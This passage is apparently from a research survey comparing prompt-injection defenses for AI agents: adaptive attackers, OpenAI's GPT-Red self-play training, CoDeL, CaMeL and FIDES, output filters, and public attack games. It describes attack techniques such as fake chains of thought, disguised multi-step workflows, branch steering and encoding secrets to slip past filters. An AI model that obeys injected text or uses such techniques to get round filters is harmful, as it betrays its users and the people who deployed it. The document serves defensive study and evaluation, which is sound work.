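Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the twelve defenses by their results. They tested each defense on the benchmark its designers had used, with the attack that seemed most likely to work. Choosing attacks this way is reasonable if the aim is to find out whether a defense can be broken, since real attackers choose too. But the gap between 98% for one defense and 71% for another may come from differences in the tasks, models and attackers.

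The researchers picked the defenses to cover a range of techniques, so "most above 90%" is not an estimate for defenses in general. They left out designs that fix the agent's plan in advance because most of the chosen attacks could not have succeeded against them. One such design is CaMeL, which several of the researchers had helped to create.

Other attackers have weakened defenses less. In He and colleagues' tests, the best attack's average success rate rose by about 20 percentage points on Qwen3-4B, and by only 11.5 on Llama 3.1 8B, when adaptive attackers replaced fixed texts. Defenses that had looked strongest against fixed texts, including PIGuard and MELON, let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks. That is still a serious failure, particularly as these attackers needed only the agent's visible behavior.

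The scenarios may have become harder to break. Kurakin and colleagues reused Nasr and colleagues' 80 AgentDojo scenarios in November 2026. A ready-made attack from a public toolkit broke 2 of them, and an adaptive program broke 6 with 25 queries per scenario. In 2025 the search program had needed 13 queries to break half of the scenarios on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two experiments used different attack programs, so this is weak evidence of progress. It suggests that a fixed template had become a weak test, and that an attack with a small query budget might also be one.

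Tramèr and colleagues' claim that nobody can automate adaptive attacks also looks dated. Nasr and colleagues' program used MELON's paper to find a way around the defense, which would have required a researcher in 2020. Nasr and colleagues still call automated attacks effective but unreliable, and they tell designers not to make defeating any particular one their goal.

### Replies from the designers

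Few designers have disputed the attacks on their work. Tramèr and colleagues contacted the designers of all thirteen image defenses, and all agreed that the attacks worked except one group, which didn't answer. In 2018, some designers had responded to attacks by narrowing their claims. One group told Athalye and colleagues that its defense might hold up better if the attacker lacked full information about the defense's random process. Another group said that it had never intended its detector as a defense.

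Some of the critics also design defenses. David Wagner co-wrote the attack papers of 2017 and 2018 and later helped design StruQ and Meta SecAlign. Chawin Sitawarin, another of StruQ's designers, built the search program that broke Meta SecAlign. Ignorance of the rule therefore can't fully explain weak tests. A strong adaptive attack is hard to build, and a defense's designers have little reason to look for a stronger one once their own attack fails.

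He and colleagues, who design defenses themselves, agree with the critics that published defenses are fitted to their tests. In response, they built ReTA, a model trained on deliberately varied attacks to reason about whether each action serves the user's request. Six adaptive attackers each succeeded against it in under 10% of cases.

Other designers now routinely run adaptive tests, though the tests vary in strength. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) trains a separate attacker for each model and reports the attacker's success with and without the defense, which is close to what the critics asked for. But the attacker starts from a pool of 16 handwritten patterns, so it may stay close to familiar techniques.

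The test in *MINE* (2026) is weaker. The filter's designers wrote an attack with full knowledge of their defense, which tries to remove irrelevant passages from a document. The attack plants two passages on the document's topic, one at each end. On Llama 3.1 70B, it succeeded in 4.8% of cases on one question-answering dataset and 23.2% on another. But nobody revised the attack after seeing it fail, and most of the thirteen image defenses that Tramèr and colleagues broke had also passed their designers' own adaptive tests.

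## The view that training against adapting attackers generalizes

Some designers agree with the critics about why defenses fail but think better training can fix the problem. They argue that if a model learns to resist only the attacks it has seen, the attacks should keep changing while it learns. OpenAI has taken this idea furthest. Wallace and colleagues write that collections of attacks from human testers, prompted models and real incidents are too small, so a model trained on such a collection quickly overfits to its patterns. They therefore decided to train the attacker as well.

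### The training loop

OpenAI's method, called self-play, repeats a cycle that starts with an ordinary task, such as researching a topic on the web, and a defending model to carry it out. The training program picks a place where an outsider could plausibly plant text, such as a search result, and gives an attacking model a goal, such as getting the agent to send a password to an outside address. The attacker writes a text, tries it on the defender and revises it based on what the defender did. Once the attacker submits a final version, the program discards the trial runs, checks that the attack follows the rules and inserts it into the defender's task. The attacker earns a reward if the defender carries out the planted instruction. The defender earns one for resisting and finishing the user's task, so it can't score well by refusing to work. Reinforcement learning then updates both models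 before the next cycle.

In one large run, the attacker's success rate dipped whenever the defender learned to stop a strategy and recovered when the attacker found another. Early on, the attacker made crude attempts to override the developer's instructions. Later it discovered what Wallace and colleagues call a fake chain of thought, text that looks like the model's own private reasoning, so that the model mistakes the attacker's plan for its own. Another research team independently found the same technique at about the same time, which is modest evidence that self-play finds attacks that outsiders would also use.

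A fixed list of attacks sets the defender an easier problem. Let *S*(*m*, *a*) be the chance that attack *a* succeeds against model *m*. Training on a list *D* looks for the model that achieves

min over *m* of the average of *S*(*m*, *a*) for *a* in *D*

while training against an adapting attacker looks for the model that achieves

min over *m* of the maximum of *S*(*m*, *a*) for *a* in *A*

where *A* is the set of attacks the attacker is able to find. A model can do well on the list by reacting to features that the listed attacks happen to share. Against an adapting attacker, that shortcut leaves some attacks in *A* that still work, and the attacker earns rewards for finding them. If training pushed the maximum down to 2%, nobody whose attacks stayed within *A* could succeed in more than 2% of attempts, even someone who had never taken part in a test.

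In practice, an attacker program may not find the best attacks, so the real maximum may be higher than the one seen in training. The guarantee also doesn't cover attacks outside *A*, which is how TAP got past R2D2, a model trained only against GCG.

Yang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *CODEL*, compared fixed and changing attacks while training Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. With AgentDojo's original attacks in every round, the attack success rate fell from 40.4% to 4.5% within three rounds and eventually reached zero, so the model had little left to learn from later rounds. With an attacker that changed between rounds, the rate fell more slowly, from 29.4% to 3.2% over ten rounds. But the model trained on changing attacks did better on AgentDojo tasks kept out of training. Attacks on those tasks succeeded against it in 4.2% of cases, compared with 9.7% for the model trained on fixed attacks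 and 36.4% without a defense.

Wallace and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a small GPT-5 model as the defender. They trained it against three kinds of attacker: a model that only followed a prompt, the same kind of model with the ability to query the defender, and a self-play attacker. Self-play improved the defender fastest and made it most robust. But OpenAI collected five of its six direct-injection benchmarks from its own attacker programs, mostly from trained ones, so the test may favor a defender that was trained against a trained attacker.

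### GPT-Red and the problem of narrow attackers

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes using this kind of attacker in automated testing with reinforcement learning to find and fix weaknesses in the company's browser agent. GPT-Red, which followed in July 2026, started as a copy of GPT-5.5 and trained against a range of earlier OpenAI models. Its training tasks included web search, email and calendar services, software projects, and web pages shown to the agent as screenshots.

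In early experiments with a single defender, the attackers often settled on a narrow class of strategies, presumably because they could keep beating that defender with the same attack. A defender trained on such an attacker's output would have the same problem as one trained on a fixed list of attacks. OpenAI had noted in earlier work that automated attackers tend either to repeat known strategies or to produce new ones that don't work.

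The solution was to train the attacker against many defenders at once, including models robust to different types of attack. No single text worked on all of them, so the attacker had to probe each one for its weaknesses. Wallace and colleagues tested this by training an early version of the attacker against nine fixed models, then trying the attacks it found for each model on the other eight. Many of the attacks failed to transfer, so the attacker had learned to tailor them to each model.

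This is good evidence that the attacker stopped sending everyone the same text, but it doesn't show how much of the range of possible techniques GPT-Red covers. Wallace and colleagues also report that its attacks vary within a single scenario, but they base this on reading examples. Kurakin and colleagues say that attackers trained with reinforcement learning tend to produce quite similar attacks. Other researchers have varied the diversity of training attacks to measure how much it affects the defense.

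GPT-Red works well outside its training tasks. Wallace and colleagues rebuilt the scenarios from Dziemian and colleagues' public contest and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1, one of the contest's targets. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for the human entrants. After practicing in a simulation, GPT-Red also got a real vending machine agent in OpenAI's office to sell expensive goods for 50 cents and cancel another customer's order.

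An ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human entrants when it had to write a single attack without querying the target, and considerably better when it could query. Much of the advantage over people may therefore come from a program's ability to test and revise an attack many times. The paper describes the same comparison in terms of an average success rate, so the 13% and 84% figures may be based on slightly different ways of counting scenarios.

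Wallace and colleagues add that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red does not cover. For a defense trained on GPT-Red's attacks, this caveat matters more than the 71-point difference, because GPT-Red could succeed far more often than people and still miss some of the techniques they use.

### What OpenAI held out when it tested GPT-5.6

OpenAI used GPT-Red to write attacks for the training of GPT-5.6, a family of three models called Sol, Terra and Luna. GPT-Red had already completed its own training, so the two did not learn together. The back-and-forth took place across releases, with earlier versions of GPT-Red supplying attacks for several previous models.

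OpenAI's measurements show large improvements. On the company's hardest benchmark for direct injection, Sol failed a sixth as often as OpenAI's best production model from four months earlier. Fake chains of thought succeeded in about 95% of attempts against GPT-5.1 and 4% against GPT-5.6. GPT-Red's direct injections against Sol succeeded 0.05% of the time. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives indirect-injection success rates of 3.77% for Sol, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna.

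Those last figures count successes per query, including the queries GPT-Red used to explore. A rate of 3.77% means one success for about every 27 queries, which is few for an automated attacker. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) also reports that Sol failed on 9% of a collection of known attacks on search and function calling. The known attacks are probably not stronger than GPT-Red's, but they come from different scenarios, and the 9% figure excludes failed drafts made while developing them.

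To find out whether the protection extends beyond the training data, OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 on four kinds of indirect attack that it had left out:

- The stronger half of a set of GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 trained on the weaker half.
- GPT-Red's attacks on unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI left out one dataset from each area, such as web search, and the whole area of agentic coding, in which an agent works on a software project.
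- New attacks by GPT-Red on the contest scenarios, with the chance to query GPT-5.6 and revise. The 3.77% comes from this kind of test.
- The texts that people had written for the contest, which OpenAI replayed unchanged.

GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of the attacks in the first two groups. None of the human texts succeeded, though the automatic grader wrongly marked one as a success.

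GPT-Red wrote the attacks in the first three groups, and GPT-5.6 had trained on GPT-Red's attacks, so these tests use new texts and tasks but a familiar attacker. They still support part of OpenAI's case. GPT-5.6's GPT-Red training contained no attacks on coding agents, yet the model resisted more than half of a set of attacks chosen partly because they had worked before. A model that had only memorized attack texts would probably have done worse.

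The contest entrants are the only held-out attackers among the four, but their texts are fixed and could not be adapted to GPT-5.6. The texts may also have become too easy. Kurakin and colleagues report that recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude fail on less than 1% of attacks replayed from the same contest. OpenAI's tests of direct injection include another fixed set of texts by outsiders, from an online game called Tensor Trust, and GPT-5.6 did better on it than GPT-5.1.

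The published results also don't include a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks, so nobody can calculate what share of attacks this training stopped. OpenAI instead compares GPT-5.6 with earlier models, which differ from it in many other ways. The company says the training didn't affect ordinary capabilities and that it checked for unnecessary refusals, so the model doesn't seem to have become robust by doing less.

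Jailbreaks happen to test how far the benefit spreads. In the system card, Sol resists OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreaks about as well as GPT-5.5 did. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-Red had less training on jailbreaks and on multi-turn attacks. That fits the idea of a set *A*, since the large gains came where GPT-Red had trained most. It is also a reason not to expect the training to produce a general resistance to manipulation.

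### CoDeL and attacks by other teams

CoDeL, the method Yang and colleagues proposed in September 2026, is far smaller than OpenAI's project but has better evidence from outside attackers. They began by rewriting 48 AgentDojo attacks by hand. Each new version disguised the harmful request as part of a plausible workflow, in which the agent made several reasonable tool calls before the harmful one. The attacker's goal and the position of the attack text stayed the same. The attack success rate rose from 6.2% to 20.8% against Meta SecAlign, and from 8.3% to 54.2% against TSGuard, a filter that checks tool calls. Against the rewritten attacks, TSGuard was little better than no defense.

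CoDeL's attacker looks for delayed attacks of this kind. For each task, it keeps a tree of choices about when to plant the text, which method to use and what to write. A language model, GLM-5.2, proposes new branches. The program scores each branch by multiplying its success rate by the average delay before the agent departs from the user's task, then adds a bonus for branches it has rarely tried. The attacker adapts even though GLM-5.2 never changes, because the scores carry over from round to round and branches that the defender has learned to resist gradually lose priority.

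The defender then trains on the attacks that succeeded. It gains 2 points for identifying and refusing an attack and loses 8 if the attack succeeds. It also gains 1.2 points for a step that advances the user's task and loses 2.5 for a wasted step. A full run takes about 14 hours on eight A100 processors, and using the attacker's model costs roughly $20 more.

On AgentDojo, the trained Qwen model completed 77.9% of ordinary tasks, up from 63.2% before training, so inactivity does not explain its low attack success rate. The results were less clear for a second small model, Llama 3.1 8B. Attacks succeeded in 5.1% of cases with CoDeL and 2.5% with Meta SecAlign, but the Meta SecAlign version completed far fewer tasks.

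Yang and colleagues then tested the model on AutoDojo and ASPI, two sets of attacks that other researchers had built to adapt to whatever defense they face. The table gives the share of test cases in which attacks succeeded. The AgentDojo column is for the Qwen model.

| Defense | AgentDojo, fixed attacks | AutoDojo, adaptive attacks | ASPI, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 17.0% | about 42% | 29.9% |
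| Meta SecAlign | 6.8% | 18.9% | 17.5% |
| CoDeL | 4.2% | 8.1% | 12.4% |

CoDeL had the lowest rate on both AutoDojo and ASPI, against attack programs that its designers had not written or trained on. That is closer to a test with held-out attackers than anything OpenAI has published about GPT-5.6. CoDeL's advantage over Meta SecAlign is large on AutoDojo and modest on ASPI. Compared with the AgentDojo column, CoDeL's rate roughly doubled on AutoDojo and tripled on ASPI, while Meta SecAlign's rose about 2.8-fold on AutoDojo and 2.6-fold on ASPI. CoDeL's rate on ASPI was lower because it started lower on AgentDojo, and its proportional increase was no smaller than Meta SecAlign's.

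CoDeL's results on AutoDojo and ASPI may overstate how well it generalizes, because both build on AgentDojo, the benchmark it trained on. The attackers were new, but the email accounts, bank transfers and tools may have been familiar. Yang and colleagues divided AgentDojo by user request, so the test requests in their main experiment were new. But AgentDojo pairs different requests with many of the same attacker goals, so a model could learn that certain tool calls are suspicious in this simulated world. It would then resist even a well-disguised attack for a reason that doesn't apply elsewhere.

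CoDeL's defenders could reply that every other defense trained in the experiment had the same chance to learn this. Yang and colleagues retrained Meta SecAlign on the same AgentDojo tasks, and it still did worse than CoDeL. This makes the ranking more believable but does little to support the absolute rates. CoDeL's designers also prepared the rival defenses themselves, and designers usually put more effort into tuning their own method.

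Yang and colleagues don't report how often AutoDojo and ASPI succeed without a defense, so the four-number comparison is incomplete here too. PIGuard's rate can't replace the missing baseline, because attacks sometimes succeeded more often with the filter than without it. On InjecAgent, they succeeded in 43.1% of cases with PIGuard and 22.1% without it.

Yang and colleagues also give no AutoDojo or ASPI results for the Qwen model trained on fixed attacks, which did worse than CoDeL on AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Comparing it with CoDeL on AutoDojo and ASPI would give the most evidence about the effect of training against adapting attackers. Without that comparison, CoDeL's lead over Meta SecAlign there could come from the changing attacker, the separate reward for task progress, or some other difference between the methods.

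It is unclear whether the results would hold for larger models. Yang and colleagues suspect that a stronger model would detect a delayed attack sooner, but they point out that a model that is better at following instructions could be more likely to follow a plausible false workflow.

### Gemini's adversarial training

Google's experience is a reason for caution about larger models. Google DeepMind (2025) said finding weaknesses by hand was slow and inefficient, so its security researchers built an automated system to keep attacking Gemini. They used several kinds of attack program, including TAP. They also trained Gemini to resist indirect injections and then tested Gemini 2.5 with adaptive attacks.

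Later that year, Nasr and colleagues' search program still broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario. They counted the model as undefended because it had no extra defense, but it had already gone through Google's training. The test was not entirely independent, since the team included Google DeepMind researchers, though they had designed the program to break many different defenses.

The result shows that training on a variety of automated attacks did not stop a new search program with hundreds of queries. It can't show that the training was useless, because that would require checking whether the same search succeeds sooner against an otherwise identical Gemini without the training. Newer Gemini models are much harder to break, but Google DeepMind's swarm of attacking agents still broke even Gemini 4 Argon in about a third of scenarios.

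Google doesn't present training as a permanent fix. In *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that indirect prompt injection is "not the kind of technical problem you 'solve' and move on." Most proponents of training against adapting attackers would probably agree. Wallace and colleagues also call robustness far from solved and plan to keep training stronger attackers alongside each new model.

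### Attackers that nobody else can use

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red inside the company, and Kurakin and colleagues report that most other developers of adaptive attackers don't release their code or models either. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the developer's test when a new model comes out. The public toolkit that Kurakin and colleagues tried broke too few scenarios to serve as a substitute.

There is good reason to keep GPT-Red secret, because anyone could use a released version to mount attacks that still work on many deployed models. Kurakin and colleagues call the concern about misuse legitimate, even though they would benefit from having such attackers for comparison. Secrecy also helps the defense if criminals can't easily build an attacker as strong.

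But reproducing OpenAI's own result would not show how well GPT-5.6 resists attackers it hasn't trained against, because it trained against GPT-Red. An outside team would need to bring a different attacker, let it query the model, and publish the success rate with the number of queries. The team wouldn't have to release the attacker. The GPT-5.6 system card lists third-party red-teaming for jailbreaks, but its prompt-injection results come from OpenAI's own tests.

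CoDeL's 8.1% and 12.4% are currently the best results from attackers that a defense's designers did not build. They come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, in a simulated world where the models had trained. For GPT-5.6, the equivalent evidence is fixed texts by contest entrants and game players, who could not try again.

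## The view that only defenses not learned from attacks escape the problem

GPT-Red and CoDeL widen the range of attacks a model learns from, but the model still learns from attacks. Some researchers would rather not rely on the model's judgment. If an ordinary program decides whether a payment goes through, and nobody used attack examples to write its rules, the rules can't be fitted to those examples. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) argues that training and filtering only make attacks less likely to succeed, and that banks and hospitals need guarantees.

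A defense can overfit even if it isn't learned from attacks. MELON doesn't learn from attack examples, but its overfitting gap was large because its check depends on a model that has read the attacker's text. The designs in this section try to make the decision without relying on any model that has read that text.

### A plan that outside text cannot change

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (2025) divides the work between two models, an idea the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) explains it with an example in which a user wants the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting at 3 p.m.

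1. A planning model reads the user's request but none of the messages. It writes a short program that reads the channel, extracts Bob's address and sends him the text.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. To extract the address, the interpreter gives the messages to a reading model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
4. The interpreter tags the value with its source and with who may read it.
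5. Before each tool call, a policy checks the call and the tags on its inputs, then allows or refuses it. Policies are short functions that people write by hand.

Suppose someone hides the instruction "delete Bob's account" in the channel. The planning model never sees it, and the reading model can't delete anything. In the notation used for training, *S*(*m*, *a*) is therefore the same for every attack *a*. It is zero unless the planning model adds a deletion by mistake. The average of *S* over any list of attacks then equals its maximum over all attacks, so the defense can't overfit to the list.

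The attacker can still trick the reading model into returning the wrong address. A policy can prevent harm by refusing to send messages to an address from an untrusted source, and Nikolaou and colleagues give such a rule. But the user wanted an address from the channel, so the rule would also block the user's legitimate task.

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, is more flexible because it plans one step at a time. It labels all data by how trustworthy and confidential it is. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES can store the text in a variable and show the planner only the variable's name. If the planner needs information from the text, a separate model without tools can provide it in a restricted format, such as a yes or no answer. If the planner reads the text itself, FIDES labels the conversation as untrusted, and policies can then block actions such as emailing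 an outside address.

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo when it had suitable policies, but that some attacks succeeded when they turned the policy checks off. Its security therefore depends on the policies as well as on hiding text from the planner. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1.

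### Checking replies for known secrets

An output filter in ordinary application code is a much simpler way to avoid relying on the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested nine configurations, including one with no defense, on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off. The system prompt contained three secrets: an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code. An attacker program sent ten direct injections per round, kept the five that had revealed the most, and used them to write new ones. It sent more than 20,000 injections in total.

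Every defense that relied on the model alone eventually allowed a near-complete leak. This took 49 rounds for rules against revealing credentials, 84 for delimiters around the user's text, 247 for a ranking of instructions by priority, and 277 for security rules at both ends of the prompt. An input filter that combined fixed patterns with a language model lasted only 39 rounds.

The output filter blocks any reply that contains text from the system prompt. It had no leaks in 15,000 attacks, whether alone or combined with the other defenses. (The paper describes six runs of 5,000 attacks, which would be 30,000, so the 15,000 may be the total for each configuration.)

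This task suits a filter unusually well because the token is a fixed string that the developer knows in advance, and harm occurs only if it appears in a reply, however the attacker asks for it. An agent that pays bills has no equivalent string to block, because a transfer to a thief looks like any other transfer.

The zero is also less impressive than it sounds, because the test favored the filter even though the filter was not learned from attacks. The program that scored leaks looked for exact matches, much as the filter did. Deep and colleagues acknowledge that if the model encoded the token or spelled it out one character at a time, the reply could pass the filter and the scorer would record no leak. Their attacker used the same score to choose which attacks to develop, so the score did little to steer it toward encodings.

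Deep and colleagues conclude that security rules belong in application code, outside the model. Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells AI security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product. Their results include a partial exception, because when they combined all the defenses except the output filter, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked fragments of the prompt but none leaked a secret.

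### Testing a fixed plan fairly

Nasr and colleagues left out designs like CaMeL because, in most of their scenarios, the attack required a tool call that the user's request did not. A near-zero attack success rate would therefore have shown only that the scenarios suited the defense. They suggest testing these designs on tasks where the agent's next step depends partly on what it reads.

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, separated such cases in AgentDojo's banking tests. In 97 of the 144 cases, the attack needs a tool call or file that the plan never includes. In the other 47, the plan could carry out the attack, for instance because both the user and the attacker want a payment.

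They then ran CaMeL on all 144 cases, three times each, with GPT-5.2 and the open model MiMo-v2.5. Among the runs that finished, attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 without policies and none of 588 with them. But the policies also cut the share of ordinary tasks CaMeL completed, from 67% to 37.5% with GPT-5.2 and from 71% to 37.5% with MiMo.

That is a lot to give up to stop five attacks, but these were only AgentDojo's stock attacks. The policies are meant to guard against an attacker who can reliably make the reading model return a false value. An adaptive attack on the 47 cases would better test whether the policies are worth it.

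### The tasks these designs lose

In *AgentSys* (2026), CaMeL stopped every attack on GPT-4o-mini in AgentDojo but completed only 30% of ordinary tasks, less than half as many as the undefended agent. CaMeL also needs more preparation than an ordinary agent. Its planner must write code to process a tool's results before seeing any, so developers must describe the exact format of those results in advance. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls this a modest, one-time job.

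The bigger difficulty is replanning. An online shop might ask for a code it has just emailed, and a fixed plan has no step for fetching it. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 user tasks require the agent to change its plan partway through. They wrote 60 tasks that all require this and combined them with attack goals to make 560 test cases. The table gives their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro against AgentDojo's fixed template. Progent updates the agent's tool permissions as it works, while DRIFT starts with a plan and uses a language model to judge departures from it.

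| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed | Cases in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.7% | 20.6% |
| Tool filter | 1.7% | 0% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 25.0% | 1.6% |
| DRIFT | 36.7% | 1.1% |

CaMeL also scored zero on both measures with the other three models in the main comparison, so its perfect security here is of no practical use. But AgentDyn consists entirely of the kind of task that CaMeL can't do, while AgentDojo contains hardly any. How much useful work a company would lose by using CaMeL depends on its mix of tasks, which neither benchmark is designed to measure. Three of AgentDyn's designers had also built DRIFT, which did best of the four.

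An agent could ask the user for permission when its plan runs out, but Li and colleagues told the agents not to ask for confirmation. Allowing these requests would probably recover some tasks, but Costa and colleagues warn that people who get too many of them tire and approve them without much thought.

DRIFT recovers some of the lost tasks by letting a model judge new instructions, but attackers can try to fool that model. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested DRIFT with a program that rewrote its attack for six rounds, using only the success rate of each version. On GPT-4o-mini, the success rate per case against DRIFT rose from 2.6% with AgentDojo's fixed template to 6.4% with the adaptive attack.

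DRIFT seems to overfit less when it is compared with an undefended agent. The adaptive attack succeeded in 52.4% of cases without a defense, so DRIFT prevented about 88% of those successes. It prevented 94% to 97% of the template attack's successes, an overfitting gap of 6 to 9 points. The same calculation gives a gap of 53 points for the learned filter PIGuard. Ma and colleagues add that rewording an attack can't defeat CaMeL if its policies are correct, although CaMeL lost the most ordinary tasks of any defense on four of their five models.

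### Attacks that fit the plan

Some requests let outside text decide what the agent does. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes. If an attacker has replaced the file, the agent pays the attacker by doing exactly what the user asked.

Garby and colleagues ran into this case with Randori, an agent they built as an alternative to CaMeL. Its plans can mark a particular piece of outside data as trusted, which makes tasks like this possible. Randori completed about as many ordinary tasks as CaMeL did without policies, and attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs, both through the replaced file. When they removed the option to trust outside data, the attack failed, but the legitimate task also became impossible. CaMeL's designers had treated the same case as outside what their system was meant to prevent.

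The problem is larger for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write out in advance what to do in each situation that might arise. These plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. The agents kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary computer tasks.

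Each branch is also an opportunity for an attacker. If a plan includes closing a cookie notice when one appears, an attacker can make an advertisement look like a cookie notice and get the agent to click on it. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The agent still follows its plan, but a vision model has chosen the wrong branch. Policies help little because the same click might close a window or open a malicious site. Foerster and colleagues expect any defense against this to be probabilistic, such as having another vision model check the first, which reintroduces a learned component that attackers can study.

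Testers can look for weaknesses of this kind without using attack text. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tests a permission system by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, as if the attacker already controlled the model, so the result can't depend on how well anyone writes attacks. Of the problem cases it breaks down, 14 (78%) involved an attack that used the same type of action as the user's task, so a rule about types of action could not distinguish the attack from the task.

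### Policies and the people who write them

Policies can overfit to the scenarios their writers had in mind, even if the writers never saw an attack. A developer who writes rules while looking at AgentDojo's tasks can block the harmful payments there but miss another way to cause the same harm in another company's software. Nikolaou and colleagues derived some of their policies from AgentDojo, so a good result on AgentDojo is weak evidence that policies written for one setting would cover another.

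A policy in CaMeL also checks only one tool call at a time. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals. Each is a routine operation, but together they amount to ransomware. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defenses, lists such combinations of permitted steps among CaMeL's remaining weaknesses. CaMeLoT addresses part of this problem by checking the whole plan before it runs, for example to ensure that an approval always comes before a certain action, but someone still has to think of the rule.

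Even a correct policy can fail if the software loses track of where data came from. Garby and colleagues found such a gap in CaMeL. Suppose a plan changes a variable only if a bank balance is below some amount. If the balance is higher, the variable stays the same and CaMeL doesn't mark it as secret, although its value reveals something about the balance. Garby and colleagues built Randori on a language with a computer-checked proof that this kind of leak can't happen, whatever outside text the attacker chooses. The proof covers untested attackers, but it holds only if the developer has labeled the data correctly and put checks on every sensitive tool. It also doesn't cover data that a plan treats as trusted, which is how the replaced file got through.

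CaMeL and FIDES also assume that the user is honest. They don't protect against jailbreaks, because the plan itself may be the harmful request.

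## Whether results from public attack games carry over

Designers of every kind of defense, including hand-written policies, have to guess what attackers they haven't encountered will do. In public attack games, thousands of strangers attack defenses others built, and the organizers often publish every attempt. If the results carried over, a developer could use a game to preview future attackers with little effort. But players attack particular models under particular rules, and it is disputed how much their attacks resemble other people's.

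### Five games

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game of the same name in which each player owns a simulated bank account guarded by OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The player writes instructions that go before and after whatever a visitor types, and chooses a secret code that makes the model reply "access granted". Other players see neither the instructions nor the code. An attacker who gets in steals part of the balance, and the defender earns a little each time an attack fails. The dataset contained about 127,000 attacks and 46,000 defenses when first released, and later grew to over 563,000 attacks and 118,000 defenses.

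Gandalf, a game by the security company Lakera, hides a password in a language model's system prompt and makes it harder to extract at each level. More than a million people had played it by early 2025. For *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) ran a controlled version in late 2024 with 15,448 players and about 280,000 prompts. They randomly assigned each player to one of three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4) and one of three settings: a general chatbot, a summarizer or a chatbot that discusses only wizards. Three middle levels came in random order. One blocked certain words, another used a second model to check each exchange, and the third used a long defensive prompt. The last level combined all three defenses. Players got a hint about each defense, and their reward for passing a level was access to the next one.

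*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning. Teams first protected a six-character secret with a prompt, a filter written in Python and a filter run by a language model. The organizers accepted 44 defenses that still let the model answer ordinary questions. Teams then competed for cash and travel grants by attacking each other's defenses on GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B. In about 137,000 chats, they broke every defense at least once.

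Players of HackAPrompt, held in 2023, had to make GPT-3, ChatGPT or Google's Flan-T5 output the phrase "I have been PWNED" rather than a secret. They had one message to do it, and the organizers had written defensive prompts for ten levels to stop them. Prizes came to over $35,000, according to the organizers' own review, Learn Prompting's *You Can't Patch a (neural) Brain* (2023). *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) reports more than 600,000 prompts from over 2,800 people.

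Microsoft's *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) is the closest of the five to an attack on a real agent. Players wrote an email to someone else's assistant, trying to make it send a message to an outside address when the user had asked only for a summary or an answer. The assistant ran on Microsoft's Phi-3-medium or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini. Its defenses were Spotlighting, a text classifier called Prompt Shield, a language model acting as judge, and TaskTracker, which compares the model's internal activity before and after it reads the emails. Some levels combined all four. In two rounds between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made about 462,000 submissions for cash prizes.

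### What the rules reward

A game in which attackers try to extract a secret rewards techniques that are useful mainly for stealing secrets. All three winning defenses at SaTML planted decoy secrets in the prompt. The winning attackers learned to extract the decoys first and tell the model to ignore them. They also had the model disguise the real secret so that filters looking for the exact string would miss it. These attacks would not help someone trying to make an agent pay a false invoice, and a defense could stop all of them and still let the payment through.

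Scoring affects how attackers work as well as what they write. A SaTML team earned 1,050 points for a secret, minus 50 for each chat it had opened with that defense, so a secret that took 21 chats earned no points before bonuses. However, teams could practice without limit on the same defenses with other secrets, and open a scored chat only when they had an attack that worked. Some also used the defenses' reactions to check whether a secret was real without using one of their ten guesses. The number of scored chats therefore understates the effort behind an attack.

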